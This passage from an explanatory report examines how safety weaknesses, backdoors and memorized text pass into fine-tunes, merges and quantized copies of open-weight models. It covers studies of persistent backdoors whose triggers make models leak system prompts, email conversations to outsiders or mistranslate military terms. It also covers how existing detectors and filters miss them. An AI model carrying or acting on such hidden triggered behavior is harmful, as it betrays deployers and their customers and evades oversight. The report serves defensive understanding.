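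The same arithmetic could make a merged model less safe if one parent had lost its refusals through large changes to its weights. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* cites a 2024 experiment in which one model without proper safety training compromised a merge with properly trained ones.

*AlignMerge* (2025) reports that models made by simple merging sometimes begin with a refusal and then give general strategies or parts of a procedure. A test that only checks for refusal wording would pass such an answer. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends attacking the merged model itself in tests, since combining the weights may produce new weaknesses even when both parent models tested safe.

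### When harmless training weakens refusals

The fine-tunes in these experiments kept their refusals, but fine-tunes do not always do so. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed attacks and defenses and tested a selection of them. They found that training on entirely harmless examples can compromise the safety of models that had learned to refuse. A company can therefore fine-tune a model on its own data in good faith and end up with one that answers some requests it used to decline.

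Li and colleagues use the term "safety alignment drift" for a marked departure from a model's original safety behavior after further training. Unlike a backdoor, drift needs no trigger. A model that has drifted may refuse too little, or it may turn down innocent requests.

Ordinary training data is one likely cause, because it consists mostly of requests followed by helpful answers. Each example strengthens the habit of answering, and few or none give the model practice in refusing. Tan and colleagues and Zhe and colleagues trained briefly and with small steps, and found almost no loss of refusal on plain requests. Results can differ with other data, settings or base models, so a company has to test its own fine-tune.

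Lost refusals and inherited jailbreaks need different remedies. If fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened a model's refusals, the fault is only in the fine-tuned model, and a corrected base model would not help unless the company also changed its training. The company can detect the problem by testing the model with plain harmful requests, and address it by adding examples of refusals to the training data. Adding refusals does much less against inherited jailbreaks. When Tan and colleagues added 1,000 harmful requests with refusals to the training data, their strongest jailbreak method still succeeded 51.6% to 75.4% of the time.

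### A defense for companies that keep their fine-tune private

Several other defenses also had little effect. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text stopped none of the prompts, because they read like normal language. Reminding the model of its safety rules before each request reduced the attack's success rate by a few percentage points for most of the base models. The best existing defense, which changes the model's internal representations to disrupt harmful answers, left success rates of 48.0% to 66.8%.

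Tan and colleagues propose a defense called PGP-Guard, which reduced the rates to between 16.4% and 33.8%. Before fine-tuning, the company uses a secret random key to rearrange the units inside the base model and rescale some of its weights. Every change comes with another that cancels it, so the model still gives the same answers. The company then fine-tunes this altered model as usual. An attacker who prepares prompts on the public base model is therefore using a network whose internal representations differ from those of the fine-tuned model.

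The defense did little harm to quality in the tests on Llama 2 7B. The fine-tune for mathematics solved 29.3% of its problems with the defense and 28.3% without it. For one of the programming fine-tunes, the defense lowered the share of answers with valid Python syntax from 83.1% to 80.0%. The researchers also simulated an attacker who guesses keys at random, and the best of ten guesses per base model reached a rate of about 30% on average.

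These results deserve an independent check because it is not obvious why the defense works so well. Before fine-tuning, the altered model responds to every prompt, including every jailbreak, exactly as the public model does. The whole improvement must therefore come from fine-tuning affecting the two models differently. Yet in the same paper, changing the learning rate and the length of training made little difference to the inherited weakness.

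The defense also helps only some deployers. A company with a finished product has to repeat its fine-tuning to adopt it. The technique comes from research on preventing merges, so a protected fine-tune probably won't merge well with ordinary ones from the same base. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the altered weights could work out an approximate key, so the defense depends on keeping those weights secret and offers little to people who publish their fine-tunes on a model hub.

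Even a private fine-tune may be more exposed than the tests indicate, because the attacker in those tests learns nothing from the protected model's answers. On undefended fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, using the model's answers raised the attack's success rate from 66–78% to 75–85%. Anyone who can talk to a company's public chatbot can collect such answers.

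## Backdoors planted before release that survive the user's own training

A backdoor planted in an open-weight model before release can survive fine-tuning on a user's own clean data. Many older backdoors fade during this training, but newer ones can last much longer. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested one that still worked at least 99% of the time after two rounds of clean training.

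### How a backdoor differs from a jailbreak

Unlike the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, a backdoor is put in the model deliberately. The person responsible may work for the developer, supply some of the training data, or upload an altered copy of another developer's model. Unless the input contains the backdoor's trigger, the model answers normally and gets normal benchmark scores. A tester can learn a good deal about the model's refusals by sending thousands of harmful requests, but has almost no chance of typing an unknown trigger by accident.

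Backdoors also differ from jailbreaks in whom they harm. People who use a jailbreak usually want help with something the developer has forbidden, whereas a backdoor works against the company that deploys the model, or against its customers. It might reveal the company's confidential instructions or send a customer's conversation to a stranger. The people running the model therefore have good reason to act on a warning.

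The best-known early demonstration is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the model behaved normally until a particular marker appeared in the prompt, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior. Later experiments test whether a backdoor also survives when users unaware of it fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

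### Clean-up training followed by unrelated tasks

Cui and colleagues used three small models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The models classified texts as positive or negative, but when the trigger was present, a backdoored model replied "sorry, I cannot answer that" instead.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model in two rounds, as an unsuspecting user might, on data that did not contain the trigger. The first round used clean examples of the same task, which gives the training its best chance of overwriting the backdoor. The second used programming and mathematics problems, mixed with some of the earlier examples so that the model would stay good at the original task.

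The table shows the attack success rate for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. This is the percentage of inputs with the trigger that got the attacker's reply. BadNet is a method from 2017, BadNet-CE is a stronger variant of it, and BadEdit is from 2024. Cui and colleagues designed P-Trojan to survive fine-tuning.

| Method | At release | After clean-up training | After programming and mathematics |
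|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Fine-tuning removes some backdoors. BadNet was gone after the first round, and BadNet-CE lost most of its effect. BadEdit survived, but it only ever worked about half the time. P-Trojan's success rate also stayed at 99% or 100% on the other two models, and at 98% when the researchers reversed the order of the two fine-tuning rounds.

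P-Trojan's success rate was 67% when the second round of training left out the earlier examples and 100% when it included them. The model's accuracy on its original task was 81% without the examples and 88% with them. A company that includes earlier examples to preserve a model's existing abilities may therefore preserve the backdoor too.

Cui and colleagues report that P-Trojan preserves normal performance, but in one of their tests the backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41% of the mathematics problems after both rounds of training, while a clean model with the same training solved 59%. The gap nearly disappeared when they reversed the order of the rounds. A company with a clean model for comparison might have noticed the gap, but most companies have only the copy they downloaded.

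Results for small models may not carry over to others. Li and colleagues reran several published attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model. Attacks that edit a model's weights directly were much less effective on modern open-weight models than on earlier ones. Backdoors that reportedly transferred almost perfectly between languages in larger models did not transfer in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

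### A trigger with no suspicious words

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger. Any long enough text activates the backdoor, so the input looks ordinary to people and filters.

To test whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, the researchers used one that made a model reveal its system prompt, the instructions that a deployer gives the model and often hides from users. They planted it in a model trained on programming tasks, then fine-tuned that model to sort news articles by topic. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor considerably, but it still worked about 40% of the time, and an attacker who can send several requests needs only one to work. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a company that checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

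Ordinary users can also trigger this kind of backdoor, because a conversation gets longer with every message. In another experiment, without any later fine-tuning, the backdoor was meant to make the model produce a command that emailed the conversation to an outsider. The model produced a correct command in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens (words or parts of words), 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of those above 700. The last figure is rough because the longest group had only 32 conversations. The harm would also depend on whether the deployer's software ran the command at once or first asked a person to confirm it.

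Wen and colleagues tried three existing defenses. A filter that deletes unusual words left the attack success rate at 90.5% even at its strictest setting, and it helped only because deleting words shortened the text. A scanner that looks for suspicious outputs found nothing. The third defense adds unrelated text to an input and checks whether the answers become unnaturally uniform. It detected the backdoor only when the added text pushed the input past the length threshold. A tester who considers length a possible trigger could do better by sending similar texts of different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behavior.

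### A robot arm and a blue mug

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested INFUSE, a backdoor for such models. The trigger is an everyday object in the camera's view, such as a blue mug. They fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data, then ran it on a real robot arm with three tasks: knocking an object over, covering one with a towel, and putting one in a box. INFUSE averaged an attack score of 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for BadVLA, an earlier method.

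The score is not the percentage of attempts in which the attack worked. For each task, Zhou and colleagues calculated

attack score = (1 − T/T₀) × (N/N₀),

with an upper limit of 100%. T is the backdoored robot's success rate at the task with the trigger in view, and N is its success rate without the trigger. T₀ and N₀ are the same rates for a robot with a clean model. The score is high if the trigger makes the robot fail and the robot otherwise works about as well as a clean one. In the knocking task, the backdoored robot succeeded 8% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it, and the clean robot 45% and 46%. The score is (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or 78.6%.

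The clean robot had an average success rate of only 29.3% on these tasks. The trigger lowered the backdoored robot's success rate from about 28% to about 5%. The score counts every failure equally, whether the robot missed the bottle harmlessly or did something dangerous.

The team's simulations with OpenVLA, an open-weight robot model, are stronger evidence because the clean model succeeded more than 93% of the time. After fine-tuning, the INFUSE model succeeded in 92% to 98% of attempts without the trigger and in at most 5.4% with it. The average attack score remained at 87.5% or higher when the team compressed the camera images, added noise to them or reset up to a fifth of the model's components. The comparison with BadVLA somewhat favors INFUSE, since BadVLA assumes an attacker who can also influence the user's fine-tuning.

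### Backdoors that appear only after quantization

Many people run a quantized copy of a model rather than the file the developer released. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026), the released file behaves normally and the harmful behavior appears only after quantization. The backdoor requires no unusual input and affects everyone who uses the quantized copy. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in 2024 on models that generate text and code.

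A harmless full-precision model can have the same quantized version as a harmful one because rounding discards information. If a quantizer stores only multiples of 0.1, weights of 0.46 and 0.54 both become 0.5. Two models can differ in many such weights and behave differently, yet become identical after rounding.

Dardini and colleagues tested two translation models, NLLB and M2M100, on English military messages that they had generated artificially. The backdoor swapped friend and enemy in the Ukrainian translation. They measured the percentage of such terms that each model swapped in 1,000 messages:

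| Model | Full precision | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 0 | 56 | 82 |
| M2M100 | 0 | 83 | 85 |

They also made two general-purpose models lean further to the right in political summaries after quantization. An automatic classifier measured a shift of 0.22 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier may itself be biased, and the shift is only the difference between the two versions, so the full-precision model was not necessarily neutral.

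The attack's success rate varied with the quantizer. In a separate experiment targeting an 8-bit format, NLLB swapped 84% of the terms in that format, 46% in one 4-bit format, and 5% in the other two. For M2M100, the rate fell from 86% in the 8-bit format to about 5% or 6% in all three 4-bit formats. Two quantized copies with the same number of bits can behave very differently, so a test of one does not cover the other.

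All four models had only about 1 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each experiment once. The attack also lowered the full-precision translation models' scores by 5 to 6 points on a standard 100-point quality scale, a drop that a strict quality check might have caught. But the results do show that a model can pass a particular test at full precision and fail it badly after quantization.

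A developer's safety report on the original file therefore does not cover the quantized copies on a model hub. A company has to test the exact copy it will run. If its software quantizes the model while loading it, the company has to test after loading. Dardini and colleagues point out that testing the final quantized models would have exposed the harmful behavior in all their experiments, but they knew what to look for. A company without that knowledge could send the same prompts to the original and the quantized copy and examine where the answers differ in substance. Normal rounding also changes some answers, so this comparison takes many prompts and some human judgment, especially on subjects where an error would do serious harm.

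### Merges

Li and colleagues list surviving a merge as one goal of people who plant backdoors. They also describe attackers who publish a backdoored adapter, hoping others will merge it into their own models. The four experiments described above measured how well backdoors survive fine-tuning or quantization, so their figures may not apply to merges.

A simple merge of two fine-tuned models keeps the full base value of each weight and half of each parent's change. A backdoor in the base model therefore weakens only if the parents' fine-tuning has weakened it. If only one parent has the backdoor, the merge halves the weight changes that produce it. The trigger may still work almost every time or not at all, because a model's response can change abruptly as its weights change.

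When a refusing model was merged with a classifying one, as described earlier, the parent whose weights had changed more dominated the result. A backdoor that came with large weight changes could dominate a merge in the same way. A company that merges models from strangers therefore cannot rely on a clean parent to dilute a backdoor, and has to check the merged model.

### Scanning a model for an unknown trigger

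A scanner has to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger or what the backdoor does. Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, uses three signs. In a backdoored model, the trigger attracts an unusual share of attention, the part of the calculation that determines which input words most influence the next word of the answer. Backdoored models also tend to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor, and testers can get the models to reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. A trigger also often works when part of it is missing. The scanner extracts memorized text from the model, tests pieces of it for these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

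Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors its researchers had inserted. Microsoft says the scanner is effective and has a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figures for false positives or missed backdoors. A company therefore cannot tell from the announcement how much to trust a clean scan.

The scanner works best on backdoors that produce one fixed response. It is less reliable when the trigger produces varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. It needs the model's weights, so it can be used on open-weight models but not on those available only through an API. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, it cannot repair a model, so the main option after a positive result is to discard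 the model.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of the memorized examples that Microsoft's method relies on. Their alternative is to take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look at the subjects on which the models' calculations differ most.

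The tester doesn't need to use the exact trigger. One of the backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and related prompts also stood out. Haselhorst and colleagues scored how well the method ranked 518 groups of prompts by their relevance to each backdoor, with 1 as the best score. For two models in which other researchers had hidden a universal jailbreak, the method scored 0.80 to 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For a reconstruction of Anthropic's sleeper agent, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

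These scores may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. The method also gives a person a list of subjects to investigate, but it cannot show that a model has no backdoors.

Other detectors examine each request while the model is in use. Cui and colleagues tested one on P-Trojan, and it caught 99% of the inputs with the trigger but also flagged 10% of the clean ones. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, a company that blocked every flagged request would reject about 1,000 clean requests for each attack it stopped.

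No single defense works against all of these backdoors. Li and colleagues found that defenses built for one stage, such as before or during fine-tuning, rarely work against attacks from another stage. A detector designed for a different kind of trigger can also miss the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*.

### Has anyone found one in a widely used model?

None of these studies reports a confirmed malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used open-weight model. Researchers planted the backdoors themselves or took them from other research teams. Microsoft's announcement also doesn't mention the scanner finding a backdoor that someone else had planted in a public model. The malicious uploads described earlier are a different problem because they have harmful code in the model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for.

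Haselhorst and colleagues tested two publicly released models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for censorship of sensitive political subjects. Such censorship resembles a backdoor because it appears only under certain conditions. But anyone can trigger it by asking about the subject, without needing a secret that only an attacker knows.

The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that popular models are clean, because a well-made backdoor would not show up in ordinary use and the methods for finding one are new and have known gaps. However, an attacker has to get the backdoor into a model that people adopt, and Li and colleagues' tests show that published attacks do not always work on current models. The experiments show that a lasting backdoor is possible but provide little evidence of how common backdoors are.

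### What a deployer can do once the trigger is known

Unknown triggers are hard to find, but once a trigger is known, a company can test its model in minutes by sending ordinary requests with and without the trigger and comparing the answers. Suppose fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor so that it works 40% of the time, as in *MetaBackdoor*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten all fail is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Each company can find out whether its own fine-tune, merge or quantized copy still has the backdoor without access to anyone else's training data. If it has kept records of past requests, it can also search them for the trigger to see whether someone has already used it.

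The company can then block inputs that contain the trigger. This works better than blocking a published jailbreak, which attackers can reword, because a backdoor responds to a much narrower range of inputs. That range can still be wider than the attacker intended. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a backdoor. The filter therefore has to cover variants, and the company should test it with some of its own.

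Some triggers are hard to filter even when they are known. A company could limit the length of conversations to avoid a length trigger, but customers would lose a useful function. It could avoid a backdoor triggered by quantization by switching to full precision or another format, but would then have to test the new copy. If the trigger is an object such as a blue mug, nobody can reliably keep it out of a robot's view. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was fine-tuning itself, or several short pieces of text spread over a conversation. In such cases, replacing the model is usually better.

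Removing the backdoor from the weights is less certain than blocking the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some features of the models' internal calculations identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language change. Disabling some other features did suppress it. A developer who knows the trigger can at least test whether such a repair has worked.

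Publishing a trigger also lets people other than the original attacker use it against companies that have not yet reacted. A short embargo, during which hubs and large hosts prepare filters, would reduce that risk. But the person who planted the backdoor already knows the trigger, so keeping it secret indefinitely mainly leaves the victims uninformed. With most text triggers, deployers gain more from publication than attackers do, and they can protect themselves without waiting for a corrected model. A published jailbreak, by contrast, gives many attackers a new method that deployers cannot completely block.

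A filter that blocks one trigger won't stop a second backdoor, and whoever planted one may have planted others. If the model handles confidential data or controls machinery, a company should therefore use the filter only as a stopgap while it moves to a model built from a different base.

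## Llama 3.1 70B and the books it can reproduce

Llama 3.1 70B is a language model with 70 billion parameters whose weights Meta published in July 2024. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it can reproduce almost the entire book. The model stored the text during ordinary training; no attacker planted it, as they would a backdoor. Meta cannot remove the book from copies that others have downloaded, or make those people filter the output.

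### The probability of an exact copy

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 that circulated through BitTorrent and that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half at random, and the other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

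A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could add, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Cooper and colleagues gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That is the product of 50 separate probabilities:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

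Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ that of the second once the first is in place, and so on. If each is 0.99, the probability of the whole passage is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The result falls quickly as the model becomes less sure of each token:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Average tries for one exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 |
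| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.871 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | 70,000 |

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.1%. For a 50-token passage, that means an average probability of about 87% per token. Most sentences can continue in many ways, so a model seldom gives the author's exact words such a high probability throughout a passage unless it has memorized them.

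Someone with the weights can feed in all 100 tokens of a passage and get the probability of each one from a single run, so they can find a passage with a probability of 0.1% without generating a thousand answers. A hosted model usually returns only finished text, so a tester would have to estimate the probability from thousands of requests, and the developer might filter the answers or close the account. Authors can therefore check an open-weight model for their books much more precisely than a hosted one.

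To check that they were measuring memorization, the researchers tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one, a novel, only the copyright notice and popular quotations came within a factor of a trillion of the threshold. The researchers also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 reproduced only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, which it could have learned from other sources.

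### Results for the 200 books

The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They calculated coverage, the percentage of a book's characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation. The table shows coverage for *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Each column counts only passages the model reproduces with at least the stated probability.

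| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three models were trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data does little to predict whether a model can reproduce it. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, yet it could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the whole collection. A developer who reports such an average describes most books accurately but leaves out the exceptions.

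Models of similar size also differ in how much they memorize. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, coverage was 49.1% with Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% with Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% with DeepSeek's first 67-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally memorized more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones of about the same size. Models memorized more of popular books, probably because many websites repeat parts of them. Cooper and colleagues note that developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates from the training data.

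The figures are lower bounds, because a longer prompt can extract more text. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens at a time from the book, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800. For other books the gain was small, so a longer prompt doesn't extract text that the model never stored.

In the main test, the model always received 50 genuine tokens before it had to produce the next 50, so a user would need half the book to obtain the other half. High coverage on this test therefore does not by itself show that a user can get a whole book. In a harder test, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most differences were in formatting and spelling. The model tended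 to stop at the end of a chapter, and the researchers' program then supplied the next chapter heading.

They call this an extreme case and expect few people to use a model to pirate books, since there are easier ways. The added risk to a bestseller's sales is probably small.

### Names, addresses and phone numbers

Personal details can be harder to find elsewhere. If someone's phone number was on a web page when a developer collected the training data, a model that memorized the number will still contain it even if the page's owner later deletes it.

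An early experiment used GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published in 2019. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text from it, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Of these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside news reports, and 32 contained contact details such as phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the text had appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 has at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained on a different kind of dataset from today's models, so these counts can't be used as a rate for newer models. But people can still download GPT-2 with these details in its weights.

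The measure for books needs some adjustment for a phone number. If all ten million seven-digit numbers were equally likely, a model would give the right one a probability of 0.00001%. A probability of 0.1% is 10,000 times higher and suggests memorization, but a stranger might still need about a thousand tries to see the number once, and would not know which of the many numbers generated was real. Someone who already knows the number, such as its owner, can test for it far more easily than a stranger can discover it.

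### Memorized text in derivatives

Cooper and colleagues studied models that simply continue a text. They left out the chat versions that most products use, which developers train further to answer questions. This training may stop a model from reciting a novel without removing the novel from its weights.

Fine-tunes and merges can inherit memorized text much as they inherit jailbreaks, since there is no particular reason why training on contracts or mathematics problems would erase *Harry Potter*. Fine-tuning can also add memorized text, such as emails from a company's customers, and correcting the base model would not remove it.

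Because the token probabilities are multiplied together, a small drop in each one can greatly lower the probability of the whole passage. If rounding lowers each token's probability from 0.99 to 0.98, the passage's probability falls from 61% to 36%. At 0.95 per token, it falls to 7.7%, which is still 77 times the threshold. A quantized copy can therefore retain a well-memorized passage but reproduce it less reliably, while a passage that was barely above the threshold may fall below it. The deployer can check a given book by running the same calculation on its own copy, which takes far less work than looking for an unknown backdoor.

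### Does a model contain a copy?

Two courts answered this question differently within a week of each other in November 2025. Both cases concerned model developers, but the answer also matters for everyone who distributes or holds the weights.

In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics by Herbert Grönemeyer, Reinhard Mey and others. The court found that versions 4 and 4o of OpenAI's model contained the lyrics in reproducible form. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the model's answers and ruled out chance because the texts were too long and complex. It did not matter to the court that the model stores the lyrics only as probability values, because European copyright law covers reproduction by any means and in any form. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*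 reports that tokens in the memorized text had probabilities "often close to 100%", the same kind of evidence that Cooper and colleagues collected for books.

OpenAI relied on an exception that allows companies to copy works for text and data mining. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied the exception to preparing training data but not to memorization in the model. OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (April 2026) reports that the company believes the court misunderstood the technology, because models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can simply call up.

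In the English case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on Getty's pictures. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about the training, because the evidence indicated that Stability had done it outside the UK. Getty had also dropped its claims about the images that users generate. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty did so because Stability had agreed to block the prompts in dispute. Such a block works on a service that Stability runs but has no effect on downloaded weights.

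Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" in the form of the model. Getty argued that the model became such a copy as soon as it was made, because Stability had copied the pictures while making it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). As quoted by Wiggin (2025), she described the weights as purely the product of patterns and features learned in training. Exposure to the pictures had changed the weights, but the trained model did not store any of the pictures.

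Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the evidence. Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the English judgment as finding no evidence that the model had memorized any of the works at issue, whereas GEMA could show its lyrics in the answers. A British publisher with the results for *Harry Potter* would have a much better case than Getty did. The publisher could accept that most training leaves only general patterns in the weights and argue that this book is an exception.

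The courts also reasoned differently about what counts as storage. Models do consist of statistical relationships, as OpenAI says, but those relationships can be specific enough to determine a whole book. Cooper and colleagues argue that the text must come from the weights, since the model has no other source when it runs. In July 2026 the same Munich court decided GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared a model to JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings, which also discard information and are still copies. They held that Suno had infringed copyright both through memorization in the model and by offering the model to the public. The comparison is convincing for a song or novel that a model can reproduce nearly in full, but not for *Sandman Slim*, because almost none of that book can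 be extracted.

In December 2025, the English judge allowed Getty to appeal on the question of the infringing copy, Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* reports. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* said the Court of Appeal would hear the case the following year.

### What an order could reach

The order in LG München I (2025), the official text of the GEMA judgment, forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in language models without GEMA's consent. Each violation is punishable by a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. The order also covers storage on computers in Germany, so an output filter alone would not satisfy it. OpenAI runs the affected models itself, so it can replace them, or move them abroad while it disputes the ruling.

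If a court made the same order against Meta for a book in Llama 3.1 70B, Meta could delete its own copies, take down the official page and stop distributing the model. The order would not bind a company in another country that had downloaded the file two years earlier, or anyone who had reposted it on a hub. The rights holder would have to find and sue each one separately. Some of these claims could succeed. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a company that downloads the weights to a server in Germany makes another copy of the book. UK law also prohibits businesses from possessing a copy that they know or have reason to believe is infringing, so if Getty won on appeal, British deployers could be liable even though they had no part in the training.

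In the United States, courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues think this could extend to models. However, the two American rulings they discuss held that training can be fair use, which doesn't require the copyright owner's consent, and courts there had not been receptive to treating models as derivative works. If Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of *Harry Potter*, each download could be an infringing distribution. The model had 105,029 downloads from Hugging Face in May 2025 alone, and Cooper and colleagues consider one million since its release a conservative estimate. American law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, without proof of the actual loss. Damages based on the actual loss can be much higher. A developer's total would depend partly on how many books the model had memorized, and Cooper and colleagues tested too few to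 estimate that.

Cooper and colleagues also explain why a court might judge released weights more strictly. A hosted developer can argue that memorized text is only an internal step toward new, lawful answers. When a developer publishes the weights, the product is the file that contains the text. But they see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than proprietary ones. They suggest that lawmakers might protect developers from crushing liability, perhaps with less protection for those who knowingly made training choices that increase memorization, such as repeating particular books.

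That seems a reasonable compromise for books, because their authors can be paid, but payment would help less for someone whose home address is in a million files.

### The data protection board's opinion

For personal data, the main European text is the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board (EDPB) coordinates the national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Ireland's authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous once training is over. If so, the GDPR would not apply to the model itself.

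The board answered that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even unintentionally. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

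If a hosted model has memorized an address, a filter and a limit on requests reduce the chance that anyone will see it. Someone with the weights can skip both and calculate the model's probabilities directly, so an open-weight developer has the harder task of showing that the weights themselves resist extraction.

An organization that deploys another developer's model has its own duties if the model retains personal data. Authorities should ask whether the organization made an appropriate check that the developer had not built the model by processing data unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement, and it should be more detailed for riskier deployments. A company using a downloaded model can't simply refer questions to the developer, but it may know little about the training data because most open-weight developers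 do not publish theirs.

Velli (2024) notes the board's reminder that people can request the erasure of unlawfully processed data under Article 17 of the GDPR. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* adds that authorities may impose fines and temporary restrictions or order erasure. These powers can cover more of a model's derivatives than a copyright judgment against one developer, since an authority can act against each deployer it can identify in its territory. The GDPR also exempts purely personal and household activities, so a hobbyist who runs the model for private use may fall outside it.

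If a developer removes the personal data and can show that the new model is anonymous, the opinion allows others to use that model even though the original training was unlawful. Careful deployers can therefore lawfully switch to the corrected model, but the board's reasoning does not cover the version they already have.

### How well unlearning works

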